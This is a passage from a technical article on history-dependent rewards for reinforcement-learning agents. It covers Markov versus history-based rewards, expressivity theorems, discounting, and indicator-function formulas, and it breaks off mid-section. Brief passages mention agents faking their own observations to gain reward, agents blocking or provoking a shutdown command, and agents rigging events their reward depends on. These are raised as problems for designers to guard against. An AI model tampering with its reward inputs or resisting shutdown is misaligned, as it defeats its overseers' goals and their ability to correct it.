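# Rewards over whole interaction histories: specifying objectives for agents with indicator functions

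## Agents, histories and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. The designer sets the agent's goal by choosing the reward. In most textbook treatments, the reward at each moment depends only on the agent's present situation, such as whether a robot is on its charging pad. Many goals are harder to fit into that form. For example, the value of a cup of coffee may depend on whether somebody asked for it ten minutes ago. A history-based reward can depend on everything in the interaction so far. One convenient way to write such a reward is with indicators, functions that equal 1 if some event happened and 0 if it did not.

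### The agent and its environment

At each step, the agent receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action, and the environment then produces the next observation. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives a chatbot as an example. The user is the environment, the user's message is the observation, the chatbot's reply is the action, and the reward reflects the user's satisfaction. A "yes" means little without the messages before it, so both the user's next message and their satisfaction depend on the whole conversation.

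An episode is one run of the interaction from start to end. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls tasks that have no end continual. Episodes can vary in length, as conversations do, but the arithmetic is simplest when every episode has the same number of actions, $n$.

The history at step $t$ is the record of what the agent has observed and done up to then. In the notation of Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, it begins and ends with an observation:

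$$h_t = o_0\, a_0\, o_1\, a_1 \dots a_{t-1}\, o_t$$

A history that runs to the end of the episode, $h_n$, is a full history. Even with only two possible observations and two possible actions, an episode of ten actions has $2 \times 4^{10}$, or about 2.1 million, possible full histories.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its general form, it takes a history and returns a probability for each action, so the agent's response to a message can depend on what came before. Because the history keeps growing, Kar and colleagues have the agent carry a compact summary of it and learn the summary and the choice of actions together.

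### Expected reward and discounting

Let $R(h_n)$ be the number that the designer attaches to a full history. The agent can't simply pick the full history with the highest number, since the environment has a hand in what happens. It can only pick a policy $\pi$. Policy and environment together give each full history a probability, the product of the probabilities of all its observations and actions, each conditional on what came before. The agent's objective is the expected reward, the average of $R$ weighted by those probabilities:

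$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi)\, R(h_n)$$

More often the agent collects a reward after every step, and the total is the sum. Designers commonly multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends, and $1-\gamma$ can be interpreted as the probability that the interaction stops at the next step.

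### Markov and history-based reward

A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, the action taken there and the state that follows. Most of the literature assumes this form because, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Markov rewards suit dynamic programming. This technique computes the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can come next. A history-based (or non-Markovian) reward may depend on the whole history.

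Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove explain the difference with coffee deliveries in *Rewarding Behaviors*. In a simplified version of their example, an office robot observes either a request or quiet, and it either serves a cup or waits. A cup earns 1 if someone asked for coffee earlier and has not yet been served. Formally, $r(h_t) = 1$ if the latest action $a_{t-1}$ is "serve" and there was a request at some earlier observation $o_i$ with no serving between that request and this cup. Otherwise, $r(h_t) = 0$.

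| Episode (observations and actions in order) | Reward after each action | Total |
|---|---|---|
| request, wait, quiet, serve, quiet | 0, 1 | 1 |
| quiet, wait, quiet, serve, quiet | 0, 0 | 0 |
| request, serve, quiet, serve, quiet | 1, 0 | 1 |
| quiet, serve, request, wait, quiet | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first three episodes all end with quiet, serve, quiet. A Markov reward over these observations must have the same value for that last step in all three, but the correct values are 1, 0 and 0. So no such reward matches the task.

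The clause about not yet having been served prevents a single request at nine in the morning from making every later cup worth 1. Bacchus and colleagues write down versions with and without the clause, since a designer may want either. Under the stricter version, if two people ask before the robot serves anyone, the first cup clears both requests and the second earns nothing.

Whether a reward is Markov also depends on what the state contains. If the kitchen has a light that stays on while a request is open, and the robot can see it, the same coffee reward becomes Markov.

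When the reward depends on history, the policy usually has to as well. Suppose a request comes at the start with probability 1/2 and never later, the machine needs the first step to brew, and each cup served reduces the reward by 0.2 for the beans used. At the second step the robot observes quiet whether or not anyone asked. A policy that uses the history serves only when there was a request, and its expected reward is $\tfrac12 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.4$. A policy that uses only the latest observation can't tell the two cases apart. Its expected reward is $\tfrac12 - 0.2 = 0.3$ if it always serves, 0 if it never serves, and between the two if it randomises.

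The coffee task is a toy example, but its structure is common. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) mention shutting down a nuclear plant in an emergency and filing legal documents, two tasks whose steps must follow a set order. They suggest that such tasks may be more common in practice than Markov ones.

### One number at the end, or one after each step

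There are two ways to write a history-based reward. The designer can attach one number $R(h_n)$ to the full history, or attach a number $r(h_t)$ to the history as it stands after each step. The second way folds into the first. The prefixes of a full history are the shorter histories it passed through on the way, $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the last being the full history itself. Add up the per-step rewards over all of them:

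$$R(h_n) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} r(h_t)$$

In the third episode of the table, the reward is 0 for the prefix "request", 1 for the prefix "request, serve, quiet", and 0 for the full history, for a total of 1. Every policy has the same expected reward under both descriptions, so the same policies are optimal.

If $r(h_t)$ depends only on the latest step, the sum is the ordinary total of a Markov reward, so Markov rewards are a special case of rewards on full histories. Armstrong and O'Rourke define rewards on full histories from the outset and use this sum to show that their definition also covers Markov rewards. Discounting can be included by replacing $r(h_t)$ with $\gamma^t r(h_t)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a requested cup is worth 0.9 if the robot serves it with its first action and 0.81 with its second.

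A utility on histories can also be converted into per-step rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from a utility $u$ on histories of any length and define the reward for a step as the utility after the step minus the utility before it. The rewards over an episode then sum to the last utility minus the first. For the coffee robot, $u$ could be the number of requests served so far, which makes the reward 1 exactly when a cup answers an open request. A cruder conversion gives zero until the last step and then gives all of $R(h_n)$. Neither conversion makes the reward Markov. As Bowling and colleagues note, computing the difference can require complete memory of the history.

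For episodes of fixed length, per-step rewards and a single reward at the end can express the same objectives, as long as the per-step reward may use the whole history. They differ in how easily an agent learns from them, because a single number at the end of a long episode gives little information about which actions led to it.

When an interaction has no fixed end, it may go on forever, in which case a discount below 1 and bounded rewards guarantee that the sum converges. If it may break off, the designer has to decide what an interrupted history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With step $t$ weighted by $2^{-t}$, always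 choosing action 1 is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 1$, and always choosing action 2 is worth $\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \dots = \tfrac23$. This calculation treats an interrupted future as worth zero. If the designer instead credited a flat 0.5 to any history that breaks off, always choosing action 2 would be worth $\tfrac76$, which is more than action 1.

### Histories and hidden states

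A history contains what the agent observed, which may leave out much of what happened. A state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment, and a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A history and a trajectory carry the same information if each observation reveals the state, but often it doesn't. In Murphy's example, a robot in a maze receives a picture of a door that could have come from many different places.

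In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian formally distinguish the sequence of percepts, on which the agent's choices depend, from the sequence of states, which determines the designer's utility. This division is natural because a designer usually cares about the state, such as whether someone wanted coffee, and only indirectly about the percept, such as whether the microphone picked up the request.

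To get from one to the other, take an average. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defines the utility of an observed history as the expected utility over the hidden state sequences that could lie behind it, weighted by their probabilities given that history. Say that someone wants coffee and asks for it with probability 1/2, and that the robot's microphone misses one request in five and never registers a false one. After quiet, the probability that someone did ask is

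$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} = \frac16$$

so a cup served after that quiet has an expected reward of 1/6. The result is again a reward on observed histories, but a fractional one, because the history leaves the matter open.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that an agent able to alter its own observations would do so whenever its reward depended on the observations alone. For example, a robot rewarded for answering requests it has heard could play itself a recording of a request. To prevent this, Hibbard defined utility on the agent's learned model of the environment. He supported this approach with two worked examples rather than a general proof.

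Sometimes the state is unavailable, and a stretch of history must be used instead. Murphy describes an agent in the video game Minecraft with goals such as shearing a sheep to get wool. A single frame rarely shows whether the agent has done that, so the MineDojo project trained a reward model that scores how well the last several frames match the text of the goal.

### Where the idea comes from

The earliest work comes from decision-theoretic planning, the study of how to compute good courses of action under uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study, in the 1990s, of rewards that depend on more than the current state and action. In their setting, the environment was Markov and only the reward depended on earlier history.

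Theories of general agents also dropped the Markov assumption for the environment. Marcus Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) lets the probability of each new perception depend on all earlier actions and perceptions. His idealised agent, AIXI, still maximises a sum of rewards that it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter replace that sum with a utility for each possible interaction history.

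In the 2010s, researchers trying to keep capable agents under control began to adjust the reward itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted, among other things, rewards that depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to make the event more or less likely. Their methods use simple operations that a designer can apply even to a reward too complex to understand fully. The indicator notation comes from this work.

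Specifying a reward of this kind takes several steps, and the order matters, because a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest:

1. Decide whether the reward needs the history at all, or whether a richer state would do.
2. Write the reward, with an indicator for each event that matters.
3. Check the formula for errors, and look for conditions whose probability the agent could profitably change.
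4. Rewrite those conditions so that changing them no longer pays. A shutdown command that the agent might block or provoke is a demanding test.
5. Make the reward learnable, either by tracking the relevant part of the history with a small machine or by training on scores for whole episodes.
6. Work out which goals the finished reward still cannot express.

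## Deciding whether the reward must depend on history

Markov rewards are easier to plan and learn with, so a designer should use a history-dependent reward only when the task requires one. Some tasks do, and for a small task, a few lines of algebra can show whether it does.

### Two doors, two colours

Suppose a robot paints the left door of a car and then the right door. At each door it chooses action $a$ (red paint) or action $b$ (blue paint), and neither choice affects what comes next. The doors must match, but either colour is fine. The robot's state contains only which door it is at.

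A Markov reward attaches a number to each combination of door and colour. Let $r_L$ be the reward at the left door and $r_R$ the reward at the right door. The total for painting the left door $x$ and the right door $y$ is then

$$V(x,y) = r_L(x) + r_R(y)$$

The two matching cars have, between them, one left door and one right door in each colour. So do the two mismatched cars. The totals are therefore equal:

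$$V(a,a) + V(b,b) = r_L(a)+r_R(a)+r_L(b)+r_R(b) = V(a,b)+V(b,a)$$

If each matching car earned more than each mismatched car, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward ranks both matching cars above both mismatched ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it only multiplies $r_R$ by a constant.

A reward that ignores history can still work in some cases. A reward of 1 for each red door gives the red car 2, the mixed cars 1 each and the blue car 0. The robot then paints every car red, and the customer is happy. But if there is no red paint at the left door one morning, the robot paints that door blue and then paints the right door red, because red is still rewarded. To prevent this, the reward at the right door has to depend on what happened at the left one, for example by being 1 if the two colours match.

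### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked how general this problem is. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward. Bob's policies choose an action from the current state alone and don't randomise. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

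- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must give every acceptable policy a higher expected total than every other policy. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie.
- An ordering of policies, which may be partial. Alice might pick out a few excellent policies and a few terrible ones, and leave the rest unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. This can convey a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps, or else a subgoal within twenty.

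For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. Their proof uses a reversed version of the door task, where the agent must use each action exactly once. In a larger example, a robot's state is its coordinates on a grid, and its task is to keep moving in any single direction.

In another of their counterexamples, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so a history-based reward couldn't separate them either.

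In their 2026 restatement of the theorem, Abel and Ho write that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and a Markov reward can express each of these choices.

To see how often the problem arises, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the policies within a set became less alike. The door task is therefore not an isolated case, though these shares are a poor guide to practice because designers don't choose their tasks at random.

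### Finding a Markov reward or ruling one out

One step in their proofs also works as a quick check. Under any Markov reward, any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the expected total reward. So if a Markov reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal, a chain of single-state changes must connect any two of them, with every policy along the way also acceptable. Changing "always red" to "always blue" one door at a time produces a car with mismatched doors, so the door task fails the check. The grid task fails too, because "always north" and "always east" differ in every cell.

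Passing the check isn't enough. Suppose the customer accepts anything except an all-blue car. A chain connects the three acceptable policies: red-blue, red-red, blue-red. But if those three must tie, then

$$V(b,b) = V(a,b) + V(b,a) - V(a,a)$$

ties with them as well. If they needn't tie, the reward of 1 per red door does the job, with totals of 2, 1 and 1 against 0.

For a definite answer, Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The expected total of a policy is linear in the rewards: for each state and action, take the expected (discounted) number of times the policy uses that action in that state, multiply by the reward, and add up. The rewards are the unknowns. The program requires all acceptable policies to tie and to beat, by at least some margin $\varepsilon$, every unacceptable policy that is one change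 away from an acceptable one. For the doors, this gives

$$\begin{aligned} r_L(a) + r_R(a) &= r_L(b) + r_R(b) \\ r_L(a) + r_R(b) + \varepsilon &\le r_L(a) + r_R(a) \\ r_L(b) + r_R(a) + \varepsilon &\le r_L(a) + r_R(a) \end{aligned}$$

The second line simplifies to $r_R(b) + \varepsilon \le r_R(a)$ and the third to $r_L(b) + \varepsilon \le r_L(a)$. Adding them gives $r_L(b) + r_R(b) + 2\varepsilon \le r_L(a) + r_R(a)$. By the first line, the two sums of rewards are equal, so $\varepsilon$ can't be positive and the procedure reports that no Markov reward exists. When a positive margin is possible, the procedure returns a reward that achieves it.

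The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the task description, but the description can be enormous. With 20 states and two actions, there are about a million policies to sort. The designer also has to know exactly how the environment behaves. A task may have a Markov reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they have to come from a fixed finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

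### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

Listing policies is a clumsy way to describe a goal. Bowling and colleagues start from the designer's preferences instead. They aim to settle Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, and they ask what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold.

The preferences are over histories and over lotteries that yield one history or another with given probabilities, because that is what a policy produces in an uncertain environment. Four of the requirements are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

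- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into both lotteries, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
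- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility $u$ on histories such that the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The change in $u$ at each step serves as the reward, so a history-based reward always exists for such preferences.

A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step $t$ (an observation and an action) in front of each. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, which depends on the step and on nothing else:

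$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

They state it as indifference between two lotteries, without using utilities. One lottery gives $t \cdot A$ with probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and otherwise B. The other gives $t \cdot B$ with the same probability and otherwise A. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both lotteries are fair coin flips, and the axiom requires the designer not to care which future the extra step delays.

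Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$. The discount may vary from step to step. The current version of the paper comes with a formalisation of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The door task violates the fifth axiom. Let A be painting the right door red and B painting it blue, and let a matching car be worth 1 and a mismatched one 0. If the left door is red, A is better than B by 1. If the left door is blue, A is worse by 1. Since $\gamma(t)$ can't be negative, $u(A) - u(B)$ would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second, but it is a single number. The coffee robot has the same problem when each cup uses beans worth 0.2. Serving is better than waiting by 0.8 if there is an open request, and worse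 by 0.2 if there isn't.

So a designer can look for reversals, in which two pasts lead to opposite rankings of the same two futures. One reversal is enough to rule out a Markov reward. Finding none among individual futures does not guarantee that a Markov reward exists, because a reversal may appear only between lotteries over futures. Suppose three futures are worth 0, 1 and 3 after one past, and 0, 2 and 3 after another. Their order is the same, but a fair coin flip between the best and the worst is worth 1.5, which is more than the middle future after the first past and less after the second. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists if the first four axioms hold and no step ever changes the ranking of any two lotteries, provided the discount is allowed to exceed 1.

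Some goals violate the first four axioms, and making the reward depend on history doesn't help with these. In a simplified version of an example from the same paper, a risky action earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, while a safe action earns 0 and scores +1. The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the expected safety score at zero or above. A coin flip between the two actions earns 0.5 on average with an expected safety score of 0, so it is better than the risky action, which breaks the limit. If each of these options is mixed half and half with the safe action, the coin flip becomes a lottery that earns 0.25 on average, and the risky action becomes one that earns 0.5 with an expected safety score of 0. The option based on the risky action is now better, which violates the independence axiom.

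Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things have many such goals, because an organism has to keep variables such as temperature and acidity within limits it can survive. They also reject completeness, since there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better adapted. They accept that if the weights on several drives only change with context, the state can account for the change. The problem is easier to avoid for a designed agent, because a designer who is willing to penalize each unit of risk, instead of limiting the average, can use an ordinary reward.

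### Combining objectives with different discounts

A reward may also need to depend on history even when none of the objectives it combines does. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that divides its days between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 per day and work by 0.9, so future play loses value much faster than future work.

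| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation tomorrow, it gets the same table and decides to play for one more day. It does this every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

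To stick to the best plan, the agent has to keep discounting from the first day. On day $t$, counting from zero, play is worth $0.5 \times 0.5^t$ and work is worth $0.3 \times 0.9^t$. Play is worth more on day 0, at 0.5 against 0.3, but work is worth more on day 1, at 0.27 against 0.25, and on every day after that. The reward for the same action in the same state therefore depends on how many days have passed. A Markov reward can't reproduce this because the state is the same every day, so if play is the better choice today, it is also the better choice tomorrow.

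Pitis proves a general version from a small set of axioms, including the four above and dynamic consistency, which requires the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions to match those it will have tomorrow. If the objectives have different discounts, no Markov reward combines them consistently. The objectives' weights have to depend on history, though if the discounts are constant, the weights depend only on the number of steps so far. The problem disappears when the discounts are equal. If the agent discounted both work and play at 0.9, the comparison would be 0.5 to 0.3 every day, so it would always play. Making the discounts equal is therefore an easy fix if the designer chose them for convenience, but it changes the goal if they represent what different people want.

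### What counts as the state

All these results take the state as given, but a designer can often change it. The kitchen light made the coffee reward Markov. Similarly, if a camera shows the left door while the robot paints the right one, a reward of 1 for a match is Markov. For the work-and-play agent, Pitis needs to add only one number to the state per objective. A designer could even put the whole history into the state, which would make every reward Markov. One could therefore fairly object that whether a reward "needs history" depends entirely on what one calls the state.

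The objection is mathematically correct. Abel and colleagues fix the environment and its states in advance, and they acknowledge that allowing history-based rewards raises the question of whether the states should change too. Bowling and colleagues suggest that the designer's states could include a small machine that tracks the relevant past. The fifth axiom would then need to hold only when the state includes the machine's memory. According to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding the exact state of such a machine to what the agent observes makes the environment Markov.

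The designer still has to work out which facts about the past matter and give them to the agent. Putting the whole history into the state works badly because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and an agent that never sees the same state twice learns little about any state.

Even when the relevant fact is simple, the agent may not be able to see it. In the experiments of *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), the agent's reward depends on which items it has already visited, but the grid image it receives shows where it is and not which items it has visited. Any memory the agent relies on must also be available after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent whose state includes its accumulated reward still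 needs that total after deployment, when there may be nobody to supply rewards. A learned model can predict the rewards instead.

The opposite mistake is to put history into a reward that doesn't need it. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that earns a reward for reaching a cyan room, which it can enter from a corridor only if it has already visited the room with the key. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the latest step and its result. It can look history-based because the same move in the corridor earns the reward only sometimes, depending on the past, but the past affects only whether the agent gets in. The policy may still need memory of the key.

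### A checklist for the designer

1. Write down what the state contains at the moment of each reward, as the agent sees it.
2. Look for a reversal: two pasts that end in the same state, and two continuations whose ranking depends on which past came first. A single reversal rules out a Markov reward on that state.
3. Check whether the past changes how good an outcome is, or only how likely the agent is to reach it. If it only changes the likelihood, keep the Markov reward and give the policy a memory.
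4. If the reward combines several objectives, compare their discounts. If they differ, either equalise them or let the weights change over time.
5. If the goal puts a limit on an average, replace the limit with a price or use a method for constrained problems. A history-based reward won't solve this.
6. In a small, fully known environment, list the acceptable policies and run the linear program.
7. If the reward does need history, find the smallest fact about the past that removes every reversal, such as the colour of the left door. Add it to the state if the agent will still have access to it after deployment. Otherwise, leave the state alone and write the reward on full histories.

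## Writing a reward with indicator functions

Indicator functions let a designer write a reward on full histories compactly. The designer picks out the few events that matter and combines their indicators with ordinary arithmetic, instead of listing a number for each of two million histories.

### Not, and, or, if

The indicator of an event X, written $I_X$, is 1 on full histories in which X happened and 0 on the rest. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow any value from 0 to 1, to cover events that even a full history leaves uncertain. When the history does settle the matter, four formulas cover the basic logic:

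| $I_X$ | $I_Y$ | not X: $1 - I_X$ | X and Y: $I_X I_Y$ | X or Y: $I_X + I_Y - I_X I_Y$ | if X then Y: $1 - I_X + I_X I_Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two formulas follow from the others. Adding $I_X$ and $I_Y$ counts a history twice if both events happened, so the formula for "or" subtracts the product $I_X I_Y$. "If X then Y" fails only when X happened without Y, which has the indicator $I_X(1 - I_Y)$. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula in the table.

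Adding a constant to a reward on full histories changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. So a reward of $1 - I_X$ for avoiding X has the same optimal policies as a penalty of $-I_X$ for X.

"X and Y" ignores the order of the two events. To express order, give each step its own events. In the coffee task with two actions, let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be the indicators of a request at the first and second observation, and $S_0$ and $S_1$ the indicators of serving with the first and second action. The first action earns 1 if $Q_0 S_0 = 1$. At the second action, a request is open if somebody has just asked, or if somebody asked at the start and the robot didn't serve. The "or" formula turns this into

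$$U = Q_1 + Q_0(1 - S_0) - Q_1 Q_0 (1 - S_0)$$

and the whole reward is

$$R = Q_0 S_0 + S_1 U$$

This gives the same totals as the coffee table in the first section. For example, in "request, serve, quiet, serve, quiet", $S_0 = 1$ and $Q_1 = 0$, so $U = 0$ and only the first cup counts.

### Counts and weighted sums

A sum of indicators is a count. $S_0 + S_1$ is the number of cups served, and subtracting $0.2(S_0 + S_1)$ from the coffee reward charges for the beans. If only the first occurrence should matter, "at least one of $X_1, \dots, X_m$" has the indicator

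$$1 - (1 - I_{X_1})(1 - I_{X_2})\cdots(1 - I_{X_m})$$

because the product is 1 only if none of the events happened. Similarly, "exactly one of X and Y" is $I_X + I_Y - 2 I_X I_Y$, and "at least two of X, Y and Z" is $I_X I_Y + I_X I_Z + I_Y I_Z - 2 I_X I_Y I_Z$.

The weights set how much each event is worth. Adding up weights in this way is an old method of writing history-based rewards. *Reward Functions*, a text on specifying non-Markovian rewards, assigns a number to each of several formulas about behaviour and adds up the numbers of the formulas that hold.

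### Every reward is a weighted sum of indicators

If the set of full histories is finite, no reward is out of reach. For each full history $g$, let $I_g$ be the indicator of the event that the episode went exactly as in $g$. Then for any reward $R$,

$$R(h_n) = \sum_g R(g)\, I_g(h_n)$$

because on the history $h_n$ every term is zero except the one for $h_n$ itself, which is $R(h_n)$.

This proves that a formula exists, but the formula is only the long list of numbers in another notation. Grouping histories with equal rewards makes it much shorter. The two-action coffee task has 32 full histories but only three possible totals, so its reward can be written as the indicator of "exactly one request served" plus twice the indicator of "two requests served".

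Choosing the events is the hard part. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (Christoffersen, Li et al., 2023) defines propositions as true-or-false functions of the history and notes that their number grows double-exponentially with the length of the episode. An event is a set of full histories, so 32 histories allow $2^{32}$ events, about 4.3 billion. Lengthening the episode to include a third action raises the number of histories to 128 and the number of events to about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Designers usually use their knowledge of the task to pick a few, such as whether the agent has ever held the key to a locked door.

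### Reading the coefficients from a table

Suppose the reward should depend only on $k$ yes-or-no events chosen by the designer, who can write down the desired reward for each of the $2^k$ combinations. Each combination has its own indicator, a product with a factor $I_X$ for every event $X$ that happened and $1 - I_X$ for every event that didn't. Multiplying each product by its desired reward, adding the results and expanding the brackets gives a polynomial. No indicator in it has a power above one, since each product has only one factor per event. The polynomial has one coefficient for each subset of the events, so $2^k$ in all.

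For two events, the polynomial is

$$R = c_0 + c_X I_X + c_Y I_Y + c_{XY} I_X I_Y$$

Write $r_{10}$ for the desired reward when X happens and Y doesn't, and so on. Then

$$c_0 = r_{00}, \quad c_X = r_{10} - r_{00}, \quad c_Y = r_{01} - r_{00}, \quad c_{XY} = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}$$

For example, let A be "somebody asked for coffee" and S "the robot served a cup", and suppose the designer also wants to penalise leaving a customer without coffee:

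| Somebody asked | Robot served | Desired reward |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | −0.5 |
| no | yes | −0.2 |
| yes | yes | 0.8 |

The coefficient of the product is $0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.5$, so

$$R = -0.5\, I_A - 0.2\, I_S + 1.5\, I_A I_S$$

Statisticians call the product term an interaction. Its coefficient measures how much the effect of one event depends on the other. Serving changes the reward by −0.2 if nobody asked, and by $-0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3$ if somebody did. If the coefficient were zero, serving would change the reward by the same amount in both cases. A negative coefficient means the events partly replace each other. In the formula for "or" it is −1, because once X has happened, Y adds nothing.

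We can also write the reward for the doors in the previous section this way. Let X be "the left door is red" and Y be "the right door is red", with a reward of 1 for a match. The polynomial is $1 - I_X - I_Y + 2 I_X I_Y$. Its interaction is the total for the two matching cars minus the total for the two mismatched ones, which is zero for every Markov reward in that task.

With more events, the coefficient for a set of events $A$ is

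$$c_A = \sum_{B \subseteq A} (-1)^{|A| - |B|}\, r_B$$

where $r_B$ is the desired reward when exactly the events in $B$ happen. The coefficients are unique if every combination can occur. To see why, start with the history in which nothing happens, which fixes the constant. Histories with a single event then fix the single-event coefficients, those with two events fix the pairs, and so on, with one new coefficient for each new combination. If some combination can't occur, its reward is arbitrary, and several polynomials describe the same reward.

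A full reward over ten events has 1,024 coefficients, one for each subset of the events. In practice, designers write a few terms and leave out the rest, which sets the coefficients of the omitted interactions to zero whether or not the designers considered them.

### Conditional and compound rewards

Sometimes an event should switch the agent from one goal to another. A reward $R$ equals $R_1$ conditional on X if $R(h_n) = R_1(h_n)$ on every full history with $I_X(h_n) = 1$. This definition does not constrain $R$ on other histories.

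A compound reward fills in the rest. Take events $X_1, \dots, X_l$, each with its own reward function, and let

$$R = I_{X_1} R_1 + I_{X_2} R_2 + \dots + I_{X_l} R_l$$

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the indicators to add up to at most 1 on every full history. If one indicator equals 1, the others must be 0, so the compound reward equals $R_i$ conditional on $X_i$, for every $i$. Without this requirement, two events could both happen and the agent would collect both rewards. If none of the events happens, the reward is zero.

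The most common case has one event and its negation:

$$R = I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$$

Suppose the painting robot reads an order slip marked with the colour the customer wants. Let X be "the slip is marked red", $R_1$ the number of red doors and $R_0$ the number of blue doors. A red car is worth 2 if the slip is marked red and 0 if it is marked blue.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the events to be unriggable, meaning the agent can't change their probability by its choice of policy. One version of their paper gives the reward after each step and weights each $R_i$ by the probability of $X_i$ at that point. If this probability depended on the agent's later actions, the formula wouldn't define a reward. On full histories the formula is well defined even for riggable events, but these can give the agent a motive to change their probability.

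### The robot at the concert venue

Armstrong and O'Rourke's running example is a robot that hands out wristbands and drinks at a concert. Each episode involves one attendee and has two turns:

1. An attendee arrives, who is old enough to drink with probability 1/2. The robot observes only whether the attendee looks old enough, and looks are right two times in three.
2. The robot gives a wristband, refuses one, or asks for ID. If it asks for ID, it always gets the wristband right.
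3. With probability 1/100, a human checks the attendee's ID as well. If the robot got the wristband wrong, the human corrects it and the robot receives a penalty.
4. The robot observes whether the attendee now has a wristband and whether there was a penalty.
5. The robot serves the attendee a drink or refuses. (In the original it can also ask for ID here, but the rewards below don't depend on that.)

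The rewards use four events: the robot received a penalty ($p$), the robot asked for ID on the first turn ($i$), the attendee had a wristband after any correction ($w$), and the attendee got a drink ($d$).

One reward is for the work at the entrance. Wrong wristbands are bad if the human catches them, and asking for ID annoys people, so each costs 1:

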